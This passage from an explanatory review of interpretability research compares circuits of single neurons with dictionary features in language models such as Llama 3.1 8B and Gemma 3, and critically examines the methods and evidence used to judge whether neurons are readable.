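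Some units also changed meaning. One unit was negative for women's names in the reduced model but positive for men's names in the complete one. Another seemed to detect questions in the reduced model, but in the complete model its activity at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Anyone who labeled these units from the reduced model alone would be wrong about what they do in the complete one.

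The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person. The search used only sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The complete model also answered correctly 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences. Testing a circuit on new kinds of input can expose this error even when its error rate on the original task is low.

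These results concern the search for circuits and do not show that training with few connections fails to make units more selective. The replication silenced units by setting them to 0, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activity, which may distort the model less. But when the replication used averages instead, its circuits had about 100 nodes for the simple choice between "he" and "she", so more faithful circuits may also be much harder to read.

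## Language model circuits traced through single neurons

Gao and colleagues trained models with few connections so that small circuits of readable neurons would form. Ordinary language models may already contain such circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are nearly enough for a grammatical task. This is strong evidence against dismissing single neurons altogether, but it is less clear whether anyone could read the same neurons outside the task.

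### Choosing between two verbs

In the task, the model reads the start of a sentence and must continue with a verb that agrees with the subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the correct verb is "have", not "has". Each sentence has a partner whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They measured performance by *m*, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

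To test a circuit, they let its neurons respond normally and fixed all the other feed-forward neurons at their average activity over the dataset, a method called mean ablation. They then calculated two numbers:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with neither) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with neither)

completeness = (*m* with only the rest − *m* with neither) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with neither).

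"Neither" means that all the neurons are fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness stays well above 0 if other neurons carry the same information as the circuit, because the model can then still choose the right verb without it.

Both numbers compare averages, so errors on individual sentences can cancel out. If *m* is 4 on each of two sentences in the full model, but 8 on one and 0 on the other with only the circuit, faithfulness is still 1 (taking *m* as 0 when neither the circuit nor the rest of the model is kept).

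Mean ablation also makes the circuit's task easier. It fixes the neurons outside the circuit at their averages over similar sentences, so they still carry whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The circuit mainly has to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers fixed those outside the circuit at zero, which removes this advantage, but the figure of 200 comes from mean ablation.

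### Scoring each neuron

The researchers could not test every set of neurons, so they scored each neuron's contribution to *m* and kept those with the highest scores. They first used integrated gradients, a method that moves a neuron's activity in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original and measures the slope of *m* at each step. The score is the total change in activity times the average slope.

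They then tried RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they had used for integrated gradients. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. For example, Llama's activation function multiplies its input by a number that depends on that input, and RelP holds this number fixed at its value for the current sentence. Llama's neurons also multiply two quantities. If these are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each quantity by the product's slope with respect to it gives 12 twice, which adds up to 24. RelP halves both shares so that they add up to 12.

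*RelP* (2025) compares the method's scores with the effects of directly replacing activity inside eight models, using 100 prompts for each. RelP matched the measured effects more closely than an older gradient method. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method independently, tested their final circuits on the original model, so errors in the scores could make a circuit larger than necessary but could not make a bad circuit look good.

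Circuits of neurons found with integrated gradients were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the feed-forward output, but somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as dictionary-feature circuits, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron counts separately at each word, so the 200 may include some neurons more than once. Neurons also did about as well as dictionary features in two Gemma 2 models.

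A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Why output coordinates give larger circuits

Each feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. A neuron multiplies its activity by 4,096 weights, one per coordinate, and adds the results to the output, so its contribution is spread over all the coordinates. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the largest 10% account for only 44% of the contribution's squared length. Preserving one neuron's contribution therefore means keeping many coordinates, which also carry contributions from thousands of other neurons.

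Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to neurons forming a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's design encourages features to line up with. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activity before this step would change the computation. No such function is applied to the output coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied coordinates of a layer's output, in BERT, which may be one reason those coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions.

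A more direct test would be to rotate the neurons' activity at random and measure how much larger the circuits become. Zhou and colleagues used a similar control with image classifiers and found that single units were special.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see what the neurons in a circuit do, Arora and colleagues put 50 questions to a chat version of Llama, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this question takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP gave 257 neurons high scores for this question. The researchers picked 23 of these that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

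They then steered each group by multiplying its neurons' activity by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, while steering the "state" group had no effect on it. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

The researchers selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions and chose a steering strength for each group, so this example is more an illustration than a test. They studied one "say a capital" neuron more systematically, varying its activity from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. In most cases, steering this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no such effect for any single neuron in GPT-2 XL, although their tasks and model were different.

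The neuron affects the answers to these questions, but the experiment does not show how often it is active in other text or what else steering it there would change.

### Neurons for the last digit

In another test, the researchers gave the model 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons that contributed to the answer only when the sum ended in a particular digit. They measured this with AUC, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the same measure for concept cells. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while a value near 0 means that the scores separate the problems well but in the opposite direction.

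For each possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron had an AUC of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. One neuron's contribution identified sums ending in 1 with an AUC of 0.999. As a check, the researchers searched for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder after division by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3, AUC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the search does not find a good match for just any property.

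The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 mentions the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. This second neuron may promote the digit 7 in both settings, which would give it one consistent effect on the output. Someone who saw only that it was active still could not tell whether the model was adding numbers or writing a date.

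### Neurons against dictionaries on standard tests

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had already compared neurons with dictionary features on standard tests in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they kept only the ten most active neurons in a layer for each token and set the rest to zero. Neurons and dictionary features scored in a similar range, and people found meaningful concepts in both about equally often.

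Some of these tests are not very informative, however. In one, a simple probe had to detect a concept from a few units. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, probes scored 0.846 with a sparse autoencoder, 0.827 with all the neurons available and 0.768 with only the ten most active ones. Neurons from a model with random weights scored 0.798. Another test measured absorption, in which a feature misses some examples because a more specific feature covers them. Neurons had the lowest, and so best, absorption score, but the random model scored nearly as well, so a low score does not show that neurons have clear meanings.

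### Dictionary features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, later reported that transcoders often learn features that match the model's own neurons. Transcoders are dictionaries that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

A neuron in a modern language model computes two weighted sums of its input, *g* and *u*. When *g* is large and positive, the neuron's activity is approximately *g* × *u*, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on the sign of *u*. If *w*ᵍ and *w*ᵘ are the weights for the two sums, the activity increases fastest when the input moves roughly along *w*ᵘ + *w*ᵍ if the activity is positive, and along *w*ᵘ − *w*ᵍ if it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

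A dictionary feature counted as a match if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6, or 0.7 in stricter tests, to those of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 3 4B, where these directions have 2,560 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so matches this close do not arise by chance.

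The table shows matched features as a share of the dictionary and as a share of all feature activations. The first two result columns use the 0.6 threshold and a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The last two use the 0.7 threshold and average over each half of the layers.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | First half, stricter | Second half, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
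| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Matched features are a minority of the dictionary but account for much of its activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. Ye and colleagues found earlier that most transcoder features have no similar neuron, which is consistent with this result because they counted each feature equally, regardless of how often it was active.

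The share of the dictionary grows with model size partly because larger models have more neurons per layer, while these dictionaries all have about 262,000 features. The share of activations also grows with model size at the layer two-thirds of the way through, but the stricter averages show no clear trend. Across all 13 dictionaries, the stricter share for the second half ranges from 14% to 59%. This share is higher than in the first half for most models, but in Qwen 3 1.7B it falls from 26% to 14%.

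### Which features come back after retraining

If a dictionary feature reflects something in the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with dictionaries that keep the 64 most active features per token. In dictionaries with 32,000 features, 94% of the features that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Only about 22,000 features reappeared in the larger dictionary, and nearly half of them matched neurons.

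The result was different for dictionaries in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared, but only about 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least four-fifths of the stable features matched no single neuron. The paper's claim that only matched features have a stable link to the model is too strong for this kind of dictionary.

Insufficient training may also explain some of the instability. In the first kind of dictionary, many unmatched features stayed close to their random starting directions, so they might differ between runs because training had not moved them far enough. Better training might find the same features each time.

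Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the dictionary and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the responses have the same pattern, the full dictionary scored about 0.3. The matched features alone scored as well as the full dictionary, and the unmatched ones scored about 0.05. This suggests that the dictionary copies the layer's computation mainly through features that resemble neurons, at least for small changes.

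### Strong activity is easier to read

To compare how clear the units' meanings were, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Accuracy was about the same for neurons and dictionary features when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest responses, but it fell noticeably more for neurons when the excerpts came from the full range of activity.

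A neuron can therefore have one clear meaning when it is most active and several when it is less active, like the earlier neuron that responded slightly more strongly to one topic than to another. Dictionaries seem to use the clearer meaning at high activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary feature matched to a neuron was typically active only about a third as often as the neuron, so the feature may act roughly like the neuron with a higher threshold.

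Even the strongest responses can mislead someone looking for a specific concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security". Half of the test texts contained the pair, and the rest contained only one of its words. The paper's main text reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons. But in its detailed results for Gemma 3 4B, the best single neurons averaged only 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and it took eight neurons together to reach 0.98 or 0.99.

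The researchers then checked whether the text that most activated the best unit for each pair contained that pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs when the units were dictionary features, and for almost none when they were neurons. Both results can hold because AUC depends on which texts are in the test. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 for "social security", 1 for either word alone, and 10 for tax forms. Its AUC is perfect in a test without tax forms, but the ordinary texts that activate it most will all be tax forms. AUC also does not depend on how rare a concept is, so even a unit with an AUC of 0.988 can have very low precision for a pair that few texts contain.

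A dictionary does not guarantee a good detector either. Two dictionaries for Qwen 3 4B had nearly the same AUC, but the strongest example contained the pair for 21.7% of pairs with one dictionary and 2.6% with the other. Having more neurons may help. Gemma 4 26B divides its feed-forward layers into many small groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token. It has about nine times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 4B, and its neurons passed the check for 20.1% of pairs.

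### How a task hides a neuron's other meanings

The small circuits and the ambiguous neurons are compatible because a fixed task rules out most of the conditions that could activate a neuron. In the worked example with eight pictures, unit A was on for red squares and green circles, so it revealed neither color nor shape by itself. If an experiment shows only squares, the green circles are excluded and the same unit becomes a perfect detector of red.

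The same pattern seems to appear in the verb task. The neuron with the highest score in one set of sentences is strongly positive for the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates before forms of the verb "to be" in several languages, negatively in English and Italian and positively in Dutch. These other meanings never appear in a test with only English sentences.

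Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case in which neurons with several meanings can still produce a precise answer. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". None responds only to red, but red is what they have in common. Someone who studied only this prompt could easily label all three "red". Some dictionary features combined these neurons and responded much more specifically to the word.

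A circuit can be small even if its neurons are not selective. If every task used 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and no two tasks shared any, the model would run out of neurons after about 2,300 tasks. With 20,000 tasks of that size, the average neuron would belong to almost nine circuits. Each circuit would still include only about one in 2,300 of the model's neurons, as in a sparse distributed code.

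### Testing neurons across many tasks

A better test would trace circuits for many unrelated tasks and count the neurons they share. Two random sets of 200 neurons would share 0.09 neurons on average. If real circuits overlapped no more than that, and removing one circuit did not impair the other tasks, the neurons would look selective for their tasks. Yin and colleagues ran a similar removal test with programming languages, and the supposedly specific neurons failed it.

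The neurons could still be readable even with greater overlap. For example, a neuron that marks plural nouns could help with agreement, translation and counting while keeping the same meaning. To distinguish such a neuron from an ambiguous one, researchers would need to check whether one description predicts its activity in every task, including when that activity is moderate. They would also need to measure the neuron's precision in ordinary text, because even a large set of tasks can miss some of its meanings.

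The circuits that Arora and colleagues published overlap somewhat. One neuron in layer 30 appears in the circuits for both addition and a task in which the model had to give a word's opposite in one of nine languages. In the opposites task, its negative activity contributed to the answer only when the prompt was in English. Its positive activity counted against the answer for Russian prompts and for sums ending in 1. The published lists include only neurons whose contributions followed particular properties, such as the language or the last digit, so they cannot show how common such sharing is. The researchers also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because they were active in every dataset.

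In a partial replication, Shabalin and Piotrowski built their own neuron circuits with RelP. They also found interpretable neurons, but their comparison with dictionaries was less favorable to neurons. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of dictionaries accounted for more of the model's predictions than neurons did, while another did not.

They also ran a small test of whether changing neurons chosen for one behavior affects anything else. Gemma 3 27B often gives apologetic and distressed replies after a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers found 41 neurons that seemed related to this behavior and multiplied their output weights by −4. Conversations rated high in distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on general tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not change. Those tests would reveal broad damage but could easily miss a specific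 side effect. For example, one edited neuron was labeled "emotional markers", but two of the four example texts shown for it are the dates and times of events or posts, and neither test would reveal whether the edit changed how the model writes dates.
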